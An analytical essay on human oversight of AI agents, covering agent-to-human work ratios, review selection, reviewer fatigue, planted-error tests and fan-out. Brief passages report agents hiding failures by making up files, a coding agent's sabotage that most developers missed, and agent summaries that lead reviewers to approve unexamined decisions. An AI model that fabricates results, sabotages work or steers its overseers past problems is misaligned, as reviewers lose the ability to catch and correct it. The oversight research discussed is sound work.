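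Agents at Anthropic now work far more hours than people do. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), the agents' total hours passed the employees' total in March 2026. By August, agents in interactive sessions, which employees start themselves, worked six hours for every hour of human work. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to 1. Commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer also rose, reaching 5.1 times their December 2025 level.

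The six-to-one ratio depends on what counts as an hour. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, explains that agent hours include the time a model spends generating text and using tools, added up across all the helper agents that a session starts. They exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. It is unclear whether shorter waits count, but if they do, part of the six hours is idle time. Human hours are the number of employees times 40 hours a week, so if employees actually work 60 hours, the ratio is four to one.

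### Why 80% waiting is not a serial fraction of 0.8

The study also found that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. But an agent can wait for someone who is busy with other agents, and the company loses nothing if that person is working at full capacity. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that s is 0.8, which would mean that faster agents could never speed up Anthropic's work by more than 1.25 times.

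Suppose agents become ten times as fast, so that each task in the invoicing project takes the agent 13.5 minutes and the lead 15 minutes. The lead now takes on several similar projects, with one session open for each, and deals with them in turn. An agent counts as waiting from when it stops until it receives its next task.

| Sessions open | Tasks finished per hour | Session time spent waiting for the lead |
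|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 4 | 82% |

Two sessions are enough to keep the lead busy all the time. Opening three more raises the waiting to 82% but doesn't change the lead's output. The lead still spends 15 minutes on each task, so the work needs as much direction as before.

Like Gustafson's figures from Sandia, the 80% is a share of the time taken with the new machines. If the agents were 100 times faster than what they replaced, Shi's conversion would give an s of about 0.04 and a limit of 26, even if every minute of waiting were necessary.

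The figure does show that even an infinitely fast agent would shorten the average session by at most 20% if people answered no faster than they do now. It does not show whether this limit matters, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

Agents can also be slow when no person is involved, so a slow project isn't proof that people are holding it up. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents managed by another agent added 11 features to a phone app, one after another. The model worked for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. During the rest, tools such as tests and software builds were running, or an agent sat idle between messages. Even with an infinitely fast model, the work would have taken about 10.8 hours. After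 a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features.

### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. Hochstein lists the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
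|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of the output, so engineers at Anthropic can't be reviewing everything their agents write. Much of it may not need review, since agents produce a lot of intermediate work before reaching a result. But if people had to check a fixed share of the output, as in Liang's model, that share could be at most about 9%, and less if engineers did anything besides read.

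Employees have responded by spending more of their sessions managing agents. The study's term for this is "meta-work", which includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein reports 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones. Some employees have built an agent to sort through the other agents' requests.

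The rise to 22% is measured in sessions, not hours, so it may not reflect growth in human direction. An automatic classifier produced the figure from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Some meta-work also reduces the direction needed later. If the lead spends two hours writing instructions that save 5 minutes on every later task, the lead recovers that time after 24 tasks.

People at Anthropic also direct the work outside their sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. If they use those meetings to decide what the agents should do next, counting only the minutes people spend in sessions leaves out some of the most important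 human direction.

### Whether agents caused the extra output

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and its models improved, so output per person might have risen for several reasons. To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month in which they had at least five agent sessions.

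The comparison adjusts for permanent differences between people, such as one engineer always writing more code than another, and for changes that affected everyone in the same month, such as a deadline. After these adjustments, adopters added much more code once they started using agents.

The researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Someone who starts building a large new feature has a reason to write more code and to try agents in the same month, and the comparison would count all of the increase as an effect of the agents. The engineers also work on the same product. If the other group has to spend time reviewing the adopters' extra code, its own output falls, and the gap between the groups exaggerates the benefit to the company.

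More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished work, so the researchers compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They checked whether engineers deleted the code within 90 days, removed it to fix a bug, or reversed the change, among other signs of trouble. They found no difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds of code. This is good evidence that the agents' code isn't mostly rubbish, though it can't rule out faults that take longer than 90 days to appear or that nobody has looked for.

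### Signs that people spend less time per task

If each commit represented as much finished work as before, and engineers worked the same hours, human time per unit of work at Anthropic would have fallen by about 80% since December 2025, which would be strong evidence against a fixed human share. But agents may split work into smaller commits than people do, and engineers with agents take on jobs they would once have skipped.

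An earlier study of the same company, Anthropic (2025), looked at individual tasks. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and examined records of coding sessions. Agents were taking about 20 actions in a row before they needed human input, up from 10 six months before. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on the study, adds that the number of human messages per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task difficulty rose over the same period from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. On the firm view, human input per task should have risen, but it fell by a third.

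However, a count of messages doesn't show how long the messages are or how much time people spend reading. More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and some were spending more time on tasks than before because they had to clean up or understand code they hadn't written. Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with AI would not have happened without it.

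METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring human minutes. It covers 5,305 coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. It estimates a person's time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. It counts each period once, however many sessions were active, to avoid treating an agent's waiting as the person's work. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI.

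The ratio of ordinary engineering time to human time ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. An hour of ordinary engineering therefore took from about 40 minutes to less than 5 minutes of human time. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

METR treats these ratios as upper bounds on the real gain. The model usually estimated longer times than people did. In a sample of one person's tasks, about 47% of the estimated unaided time was for work the person wouldn't have done without AI. The method also misses anyone who reads for ten minutes without typing, as a careful reviewer does for much of the day. One month of data can't show whether the human share is falling.

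### Where the time goes in other companies

Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude, including law firms, trucking companies and start-ups. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results are not estimates for the whole economy (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). The companies reported few layoffs, but most were hiring less. The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing people's roles around AI, so the amount of direction a job needs may depend on the organization as well as the model.

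The interviews also show that a company could easily miscount human time. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes what employees call a "Claude grenade", in which someone generates a long document in seconds and sends it to colleagues, who then need more than ten minutes to work out what it means. In one case, an IT department received seven pages of instructions. The sender's records would show a large time saving, although the human work had only moved to someone else.

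Employees may also conceal the time they save. At one company, an executive found that staff hid the ten hours a week they saved because they wanted to spend them walking their dogs. Employees had little reason to disclose the savings, since of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. An estimate based on 40 hours per employee, like the one in the staff study, would include these saved hours as human work.

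In other cases, people have good reason to spend more time on a task than it requires. One law firm has junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, though one reader might be enough, so that the juniors develop judgment and the firm has experienced reviewers in ten years.

### Measuring how much human time the work needs

Records like these show how much time people spent, which may differ from how much the work needed, so a limit calculated from them can be too low or too high. If 2 of the lead's 4 hours on the invoicing project went to meetings that changed no decision, the firm could cut s from 0.1 to 0.05 without better agents, and the limit would rise from 10 to 20. If the lead approved tasks without reading them properly, the work may have needed more than 4 hours, which would put the limit below 10.

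The most useful measurement would be the human minutes per unit of finished work, on the same mix of tasks, for each new generation of models. Researchers could choose a few hundred jobs of different kinds and sizes, and count a job as finished only when it passes an agreed test and needs no repair for 90 days. They would have to include everyone's time, including the hours colleagues spend in meetings or deciphering long documents.

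For the invoicing project, the possible results would look like this.

| Human minutes with three successive models | Limit on the overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 240, 240, 240 | stays at 10 |
| 240, 120, 60 | rises from 10 to 20 to 40 |
| 240, 60, 50 | rises from 10 to 40, then levels off near 48 |

Comparing small jobs with large ones would also test whether human time grows in proportion to the work.

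Two further experiments would help explain the results. Researchers could halve the review time on randomly chosen jobs and see whether more errors get through. If no more do, part of the review was habit. Researchers could also let the same model do ten times as much work on each job, for instance by testing several solutions. If people then needed much less time to reach the same quality, machine work could replace human direction within a single generation of models, which would suggest a higher σ.

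Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. These figures would be valuable, but the share of research that AI performs can rise while each result takes as much human time as before. Measuring human minutes per finished job would show whether that is happening. It wouldn't require a comparison group working without AI, which METR found hard to recruit. But companies retire old models, so someone would have to measure each generation while it is still in use.

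## Can selection and summaries stretch human attention?

Engineers at Anthropic would need more than ten working weeks to read what their agents write in one week, so they have to choose what to look at. If a filter showed them only the decisions that need a person and summarized the rest, a few hours of human direction could cover far more work. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his research on how organizations make decisions, set out this reasoning in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World".

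### Simon's economics of attention

Herbert Simon argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. He compared this to his neighbors' pair of rabbits, which soon multiplied. Rabbits eat lettuce, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes this passage, along with Simon's argument that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. When he had friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including their reading time, the answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. The "Claude grenade" is a recent example of this burden on recipients, since the colleagues who receive it spend far more time on it than the sender did.

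Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without asking whether the officials who read the messages, including the foreign minister, could cope with more of them. A firm that buys faster agents when its reviewers already have a backlog makes the same mistake.

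Simon's rule was that a computer or a new department saves other people's attention only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". It has to take in more of the information that others used to receive than it gives out. According to *Information and Attention*, Simon thought it could do this by storing information that others would otherwise have to receive, or by turning that information into something that takes less time to absorb.

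Suppose agents send the lead of the invoicing project 60 messages a day, each of which takes a minute to read. Another agent condenses them into a digest that takes 10 minutes to read, which saves the lead 50 minutes. If the lead doubts the digest and also reads 20 of the original messages, the saving falls to 30 minutes. If the lead reads all 60, the digest adds 10 minutes of reading.

### What Simon's discussants added

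The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who discussed the essay with Simon, pointed out that a person paying attention to something has to notice it, keep track of it, interpret it, decide on a response, carry out that response, and learn from the result. A filter mainly helps with noticing. If the lead spends 2 of the 15 minutes per task finding what matters, a perfect filter would cut the human time on the invoicing project from 4 hours to about 3 hours and 28 minutes. That would raise the limit on the speedup only from 10 to 11.5, unless the filter also removed some of the sixteen decisions.

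Deutsch also thought organizations need some redundancy, so that one bottleneck can't keep important information from everybody. And he worried that Simon would throw out too much history, which people need to interpret anything new. A lead who sees only today's exceptions may not know that two customers with the same name caused trouble last year.

The economist Martin Shubik agreed with Simon that the best information system isn't necessarily the one that processes the most data. He said that full accounts do little to protect an ordinary stockholder, because it is easy to swindle people with financial details and footnotes they don't understand. A complete log of an agent's actions could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

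### Choosing 80 decisions out of 200

Suppose the firm's agents now make 200 decisions a day that the lead could review, at 3 minutes each. Reviewing them all would take 10 hours. The lead has 4 hours left after setting new tasks, which is enough for 80. The best ones to review are those where a minute of review prevents the largest expected loss:

loss prevented per minute = (chance of a mistake × chance that review fixes it × cost of the mistake) / minutes of review

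The figures below are invented.

| Decision | Number a day | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Chance that review fixes it | Loss prevented per review | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging customer records | 30 | 2% | $2,000 | 80% | $32.00 | $10.67 |
| Issuing refunds | 50 | 2% | $500 | 90% | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| Changing database settings | 40 | 5% | $1,000 | 4% | $2.00 | $0.67 |
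| Formatting reports | 80 | 20% | $5 | 90% | $0.90 | $0.30 |

By this measure the lead should review the 30 merges and the 50 refunds. Other ways of choosing do worse.

| Decisions the lead reviews | Time | Expected loss prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 h | $1,562 |
| The 80 with the most loss prevented per minute | 4 h | $1,410 |
| The 80 with the highest chance × cost of a mistake | 4 h | $1,130 |
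| 80 at random | 4 h | $625 |
| The 80 most likely to contain a mistake | 4 h | $72 |

With good selection, the lead prevents 90% of the preventable loss in 40% of the time. The formula excludes the database settings because the lead knows too little about databases to spot most of the mistakes. But those settings cost the firm $2,000 a day, more than any other item. A database specialist who could fix half of the mistakes would prevent $25 of loss per review, so the firm might do better to find one than to have the lead check refunds.

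### When the estimates are wrong

Some errors in the estimates do no harm. If the firm thinks its agents get 1 merge in 500 wrong when the true figure is 1 in 50, it values reviewing a merge at $3.20 instead of $32. All the merges still rank among the top 80.

If the firm thinks the figure is 1 in 1,000, the estimate falls to $1.60, below that of the database settings. The lead then reviews 50 refunds and 30 settings and prevents only $510 in losses a day, so choosing at random would be better. The lead would not discover the problem from these reviews, because none would involve a merge. If the firm set aside eight of the 80 reviews for random checks, about 1.2 of these a day would be merges, and the lead would take an average of about 52 working days to catch the first bad one.

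Rare disasters are even harder to estimate. Suppose each formatted report has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, perhaps by sending one customer's data to another. That adds $100 to the report's expected cost and moves it from the bottom of the list to the top. At 80 reports a day, the firm would take about five years to produce 100,000, so its records would probably contain no sign of the danger for a long time.

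### How much ranking has helped in tests

Researchers have tried several versions of this calculation. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking AI outputs by the chance that they are wrong, whether a reviewer can act on the error, its impact and the cost of review. On the paper's benchmark, with time to review 20% of the outputs, this ranking nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that gain depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

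*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a score that predicts how a human reader would respond to each case and how much that response would improve the decision. The test covered 25 reader-task pairings, with budgets that allowed review of 5% to 50% of cases. Under one set of payoffs, the score always beat a method that considered the payoffs but ignored what the reader could add. Under a second set, it led or tied at most budgets. It had no consistent advantage under a third, which served as a negative control. Predicting what a reader will contribute can therefore help, though not in every kind of work.

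*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulated a different job, in which people's answers correct AI estimates on 100 questions. A method that learned where human answers were most useful needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer of them to match the accuracy of spreading them evenly. The same reduction would cut the lead's 4 hours to a little over 3. Selection helps most when a few decisions matter far more than the rest, so the gain is much larger in the example of the 200 decisions, where a review of a merge is worth about 35 times as much as a review of a report.

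The agents' error rates will also change as developers update the agents, so last year's ranking may be wrong this year. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) addresses this with methods that adjust which cases experts review as new decisions come in. In its experiments, the methods kept errors under control with less expert review than the alternatives needed.

### When more review catches less

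The example assumed that the lead's eightieth review is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who starts out perfect but gets tired. After a set number of reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action drops by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. An AI model and fixed rules scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk, and those above a threshold went to the reviewer.

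| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that it follows from the way the simulation assumes people tire.

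Suppose the lead tires after 50 reviews, at Turan's rate, and the decisions arrive in random order. Reviewing the best 80 would then prevent about $1,250 of losses a day. Reviewing all 200 would take two and a half times as long and prevent only about $750, because many of the merges would arrive when the lead was already tired. A lead who could check the best 80 first would lose nothing by then reviewing the rest. So extra reviews do harm in this model only if they use up attention before the important decisions arrive. That could easily happen with agents that work all day, since the lead can't put off every decision until evening to sort them.

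Turan also had an AI model label the same actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one labeled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might disagree less than this, or more. But if they differ on what counts as a serious risk, a filter can't find the right ranking just by learning from more data.

### Who writes the summary

Whoever sets the filter therefore makes some of the decisions that the lead appears to make, and so does whoever writes the summaries. Suppose an agent reports that it merged 212 duplicate customer records and that all tests passed. Nine of those merges were based only on a matching name, a case the tests did not cover. The report is accurate and takes a few seconds to read, but the lead approves it without knowing there was a decision to make about those nine.

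Agents can also misjudge which matters are urgent, as the engineer at Anthropic complained, and an agent that sorts other agents' requests may do the same. If the sorter runs on the same model as the other agents, it may miss the same mistakes they do. Deutsch's redundancy would help, because a second system, built differently, could send the lead a few unsummarized cases a day or compare each summary with the log of what the agent did.

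Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied how 17 experienced developers oversee software agents. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Twelve worked at the same company, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review. Developers who rely on plans and tests even for small tasks seem likely to rely on them more for large ones.

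Simon protected himself from persuasive people with a rule from his father, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman," because he needed time to find the flaw in an argument. An agent's summary of its own work is also an argument for approving it, so the lead might look at the list of changed records before reading the agent's explanation.

### Confidence without detection

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people notice faults in an agent's work. They asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt.

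Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible. They often missed silent defects, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. The researchers chose the faults, and people may check their own firm's code more carefully than code in an experiment. The comparison is still useful because the same people did well with visible failures and badly with silent ones.

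Filters that look for failed tests would show the lead the failures people already notice and miss the silent ones. A more useful filter would produce new evidence, for instance by running the code on unusual customer records and showing the lead any surprising result.

The researchers had also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that after seeing the system do well, "then I become mindless". Others deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which can be sensible. But ranking reviews by expected loss makes complacency more likely. In the invoicing example, about one in ten of the 200 decisions contains a mistake, mostly in the formatting of reports. The 80 that the lead reviews are rightly chosen for the money at stake, but only one in 50 of them contains a mistake, so the lead approves nearly all of them.

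### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on oversight that weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is a general problem with human oversight of agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh also worked on the 2025 case against fully autonomous agents. The paper starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators lose skills they don't practice, as Branwen also described, so they are least prepared when the machine fails. Two causes are automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and a loss of vigilance when a system rarely needs help.

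The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for lost skill includes a 2025 observational study, conducted at several centers, of the risk that doctors who use AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, become less skilled. This is close to what a firm needs to know about its reviewers, but an observational study can't rule out that other changes at the same time caused any loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite, as initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is very different from reviewing an agent's payments, and a change in brain activity isn't in itself a loss of ability.

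In a more directly relevant 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on bad AI advice when the system made them think before accepting it, for example by having them decide for themselves first. But users may like such systems less, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer trains the next model on approvals, the model learns to write confident summaries that people can skim, and the next reviewer looks even less closely. They do not measure the whole loop, but they give evidence for some of its steps. For example, users prefer and trust models that agree with them, and researchers have caught agents hiding failures by making up files.

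The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions, often as part of a long plan. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible.

Less vigilance also doesn't have to mean more harm if agents improve fast enough. Suppose the agents' error rate in merging records falls from 2% to 0.5%, while the share of mistakes the lead catches falls from 80% to 30%. The expected loss from missed mistakes would fall slightly, from $8 to $7 per merge. But each review would prevent only $3 of expected losses instead of $32, so a competitor could much more easily justify removing the lead.

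### Remedies and what they cost

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings: making reviewers stop and think, choosing which decisions need approval, monitoring the quality of reviews, training, scheduling, and the design of the reviewer's job. Several of these save attention. Machines can check whatever doesn't require judgment, and clear limits on what an agent may do alone lead to fewer approval requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions, as well as a maximum load for each reviewer.

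Other remedies use some of the lead's attention. Suppose the lead has to write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which adds 2 minutes to each review. The lead could review 48 decisions a day instead of 80. If the firm requires this only for the 30 merges, the lead has to give up 20 refund reviews, which would have prevented $180 of losses. The extra step pays for itself if it raises the share of bad merges that the lead catches by more than 15 percentage points. A lead who already catches 90% can't improve by that much, but one who has started to approve everything could.

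Breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI also take time out of the day. Both papers recommend that people keep doing some of the work themselves so they can still judge it. A half day of this each week would take up about a tenth of the lead's available hours. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to have no stake in approving the output and no targets that reward speed over care.

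Monitoring can show whether these measures work. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention, or the agents may have become easier to review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that keeping such records of reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to produce good numbers without reviewing any better. For example, a reviewer could leave each request open for three minutes without reading it.

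### Planted errors

A more direct test is to plant known errors in the agents' output and see whether the reviewer finds them. Airport security does this with software that adds images of forbidden objects to X-rays of bags. Both papers suggest doing the same for agents. Four planted errors a day would take 12 minutes of the lead's time and more than triple the number of errors the lead encounters, which might also help keep the lead alert.

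Researchers could also use planted errors to test whether filters stretch human attention. They could give several groups of reviewers the same 4 hours to review the same 200 decisions, with 20 planted errors among the decisions. One group would review the decisions without a filter, and another would use a ranking and summaries. The researchers would need to plant the errors before the filter runs, so that they can count the ones it leaves out. The results might look like this.

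| | Planted errors shown to reviewers | Caught, out of those shown | Caught, out of all 20 | Share of all errors caught per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8 | 75% | 6 | 7.5% |
| Good filter | 15 | 60% | 9 | 11.25% |
| Poor filter | 5 | 60% | 3 | 3.75% |

In this example, reviewers who use the good filter are less vigilant than those without one, perhaps because they trust its summaries, but they still catch 50% more errors. If a study counted only the errors reviewers were shown, the filter would appear to make review worse. A third group could use the ranking without the summaries to show which of the two makes the difference.

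The planted errors would have to include defects that cause no visible failure as well as obvious failures, and the researchers should weight each error by the harm it would do, since twenty misspelled headings matter less than one wrong merge. They would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The study should last for months, because a filter that doubles the number of errors people catch in its first week might still leave them less able to find errors a year later. To detect this, researchers should test each group without the filter at the start and again at the end.

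## Can people direct many agents at once by batching and working asynchronously?

A filter reduces what the lead has to read, but the lead also loses time waiting for agents to finish. Each task in the invoicing project takes the agent 2 hours and 15 minutes and the lead 15 minutes, so a lead who directs only that project is idle 90% of the time. The lead can use this time to direct agents on other projects. Working asynchronously gets more projects done in the same time, though no single project finishes sooner.

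For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most had started doing so to fill idle time. They typically ran three sessions, and their usual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one had sent small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can control the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it as

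fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too low, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If an agent works for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the lead's time, the lead can attend to five others while it runs, which gives a fan-out of 25/5 + 1 = 6 agents. The formula assumes that the agents are alike and independent, and it leaves the lead no time for anything else.

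For the invoicing project, the formula gives 135/15 + 1 = 10 agents. If the agents become ten times as fast, it gives only 1.9, because each agent needs instructions sooner. The lead finishes four tasks an hour in both cases, so running more agents doesn't necessarily mean getting more done. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that a designer can increase neglect time by slowing the robot down.

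In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with races in simulated mazes. Eight people competed for cash prizes to find ten targets, and each had 18 robots available. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once. (By this measure, the lead with six agents would score five, because one agent is always stopped for review.)

| Type of robot | Standard maze | Fewer obstacles | Smaller screen |
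|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way around obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

All three types of robot had the same controls, so each should have needed about the same effort per interaction. Olsen and Wood estimated this effort from how long the robots kept moving after a command, and in the standard maze it was nearly equal. When they tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

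Neglect time counts only if the person can look away from the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) includes timings for CowPilot, an agent that uses websites. On standard tasks the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and people intervened for 23.9 seconds, which would give a fan-out of almost 5. But users had to watch each step in case they needed to intervene, so they could hardly have directed a second agent. A developer can direct another agent while waiting for the first, but not while monitoring it, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), which observed 19 developers, lists monitoring and waiting as separate stages of supervision.

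### Requests that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the formula overestimates capacity because it leaves out the time robots spend waiting for attention. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the lead takes 5 minutes to notice each finished agent, the fan-out falls from 6 to 25/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3.5.

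In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. A drone that needed attention waited an average of 35 seconds if the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds if the operator hadn't noticed. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% even when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

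Unlike a drone, which can fly into danger when neglected, a neglected coding agent usually sits idle. The lead can make up for some of the idle time by opening more sessions, and better alerts would reduce it. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run together and flags agents that need attention. In a test, 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small coding tasks. With the tool, they ran 3.25 agents at peak instead of 2.31 and completed 63% more tasks per minute. They also said they were much better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed help.

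However, the developers reported no significant improvement in their control over the agents, and they didn't have to review the code or merge it into a shared project. The gain would probably be smaller if they had to read the code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

Even careful reviewers need some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each agent can work unattended for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the lead's attention, four agents would keep the lead busy 67% of the time. By that standard, the lead should run four agents instead of six.

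### Batching

Osmani's advice to review several agents' work in one sitting would save some of the time people lose when they switch between agents. If a switch takes time c and the lead reviews n results after switching only once, the switching time averages c/n per review. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with five to twenty agents on busy days, and says he can cope with about six on a good day. He lets several agents finish before reviewing their work together, and says this has helped him more than any tool he has installed.

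Danjou cites Gloria Mark's finding that people take more than 20 minutes to return fully to interrupted work, and Sophie Leroy's that part of their attention stays on the previous task. But the people Mark studied usually worked on two other tasks before returning, so not all of the 20 minutes was lost to switching, and c is probably a good deal smaller. Olsen and Wood's races also suggest that switching takes effort. When the bouncing robots went faster and people could run fewer of them, the effort per interaction fell by 28%, which Olsen and Wood attribute to less monitoring and switching.

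Suppose switching takes 10 minutes, each review takes 5, and a result arrives every 20 minutes.

| Results per batch | Lead's time per result | Lead's time per hour | Average time from result to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 min | 45 min | 15 min |
| 2 | 10 min | 30 min | 28 min |
| 5 | 7 min | 21 min | 65 min |
| 10 | 6 min | 18 min | 128 min |

Reviewing results in pairs saves the lead 15 minutes an hour and delays the average answer by about 13 minutes. Going from batches of five to batches of ten saves only 3 more minutes an hour and delays the average answer by another hour.

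During that extra hour, an agent either sits idle or builds on work that may be wrong. Suppose one result in five contains a mistake, and every 10 minutes the agent builds on it adds a minute to the lead's repair time. Batches of ten would then need 1.25 more minutes of repair per result than batches of five, which is more than the minute they save on switching. Faster agents make this worse because they build more on each mistake before anyone sees it.

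Batching also helps less when the results have little in common. A lead who reviews ten tasks from the invoicing project has to recall only that project, but a lead who reviews ten tasks from ten projects has to recall all ten. Danjou sometimes runs a single agent when he needs to think hard about its work.

### Why queues grow near full load

Results can pile up even if the lead reviews each one as soon as possible. Suppose the lead can review 12 results an hour on average, and results arrive at random. With the usual assumption about how much review times vary, the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its review is

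5 minutes / (1 − load)

where load is the share of the lead's time that reviews take up. This comes to 10 minutes at 50% load, 50 minutes at 90% and 100 minutes at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% load gets only 0.6 more reviews done per hour but doubles the delay. The lead can't use a quiet half hour to review results that haven't arrived yet, and a lead with little spare time takes a long while to clear a backlog.

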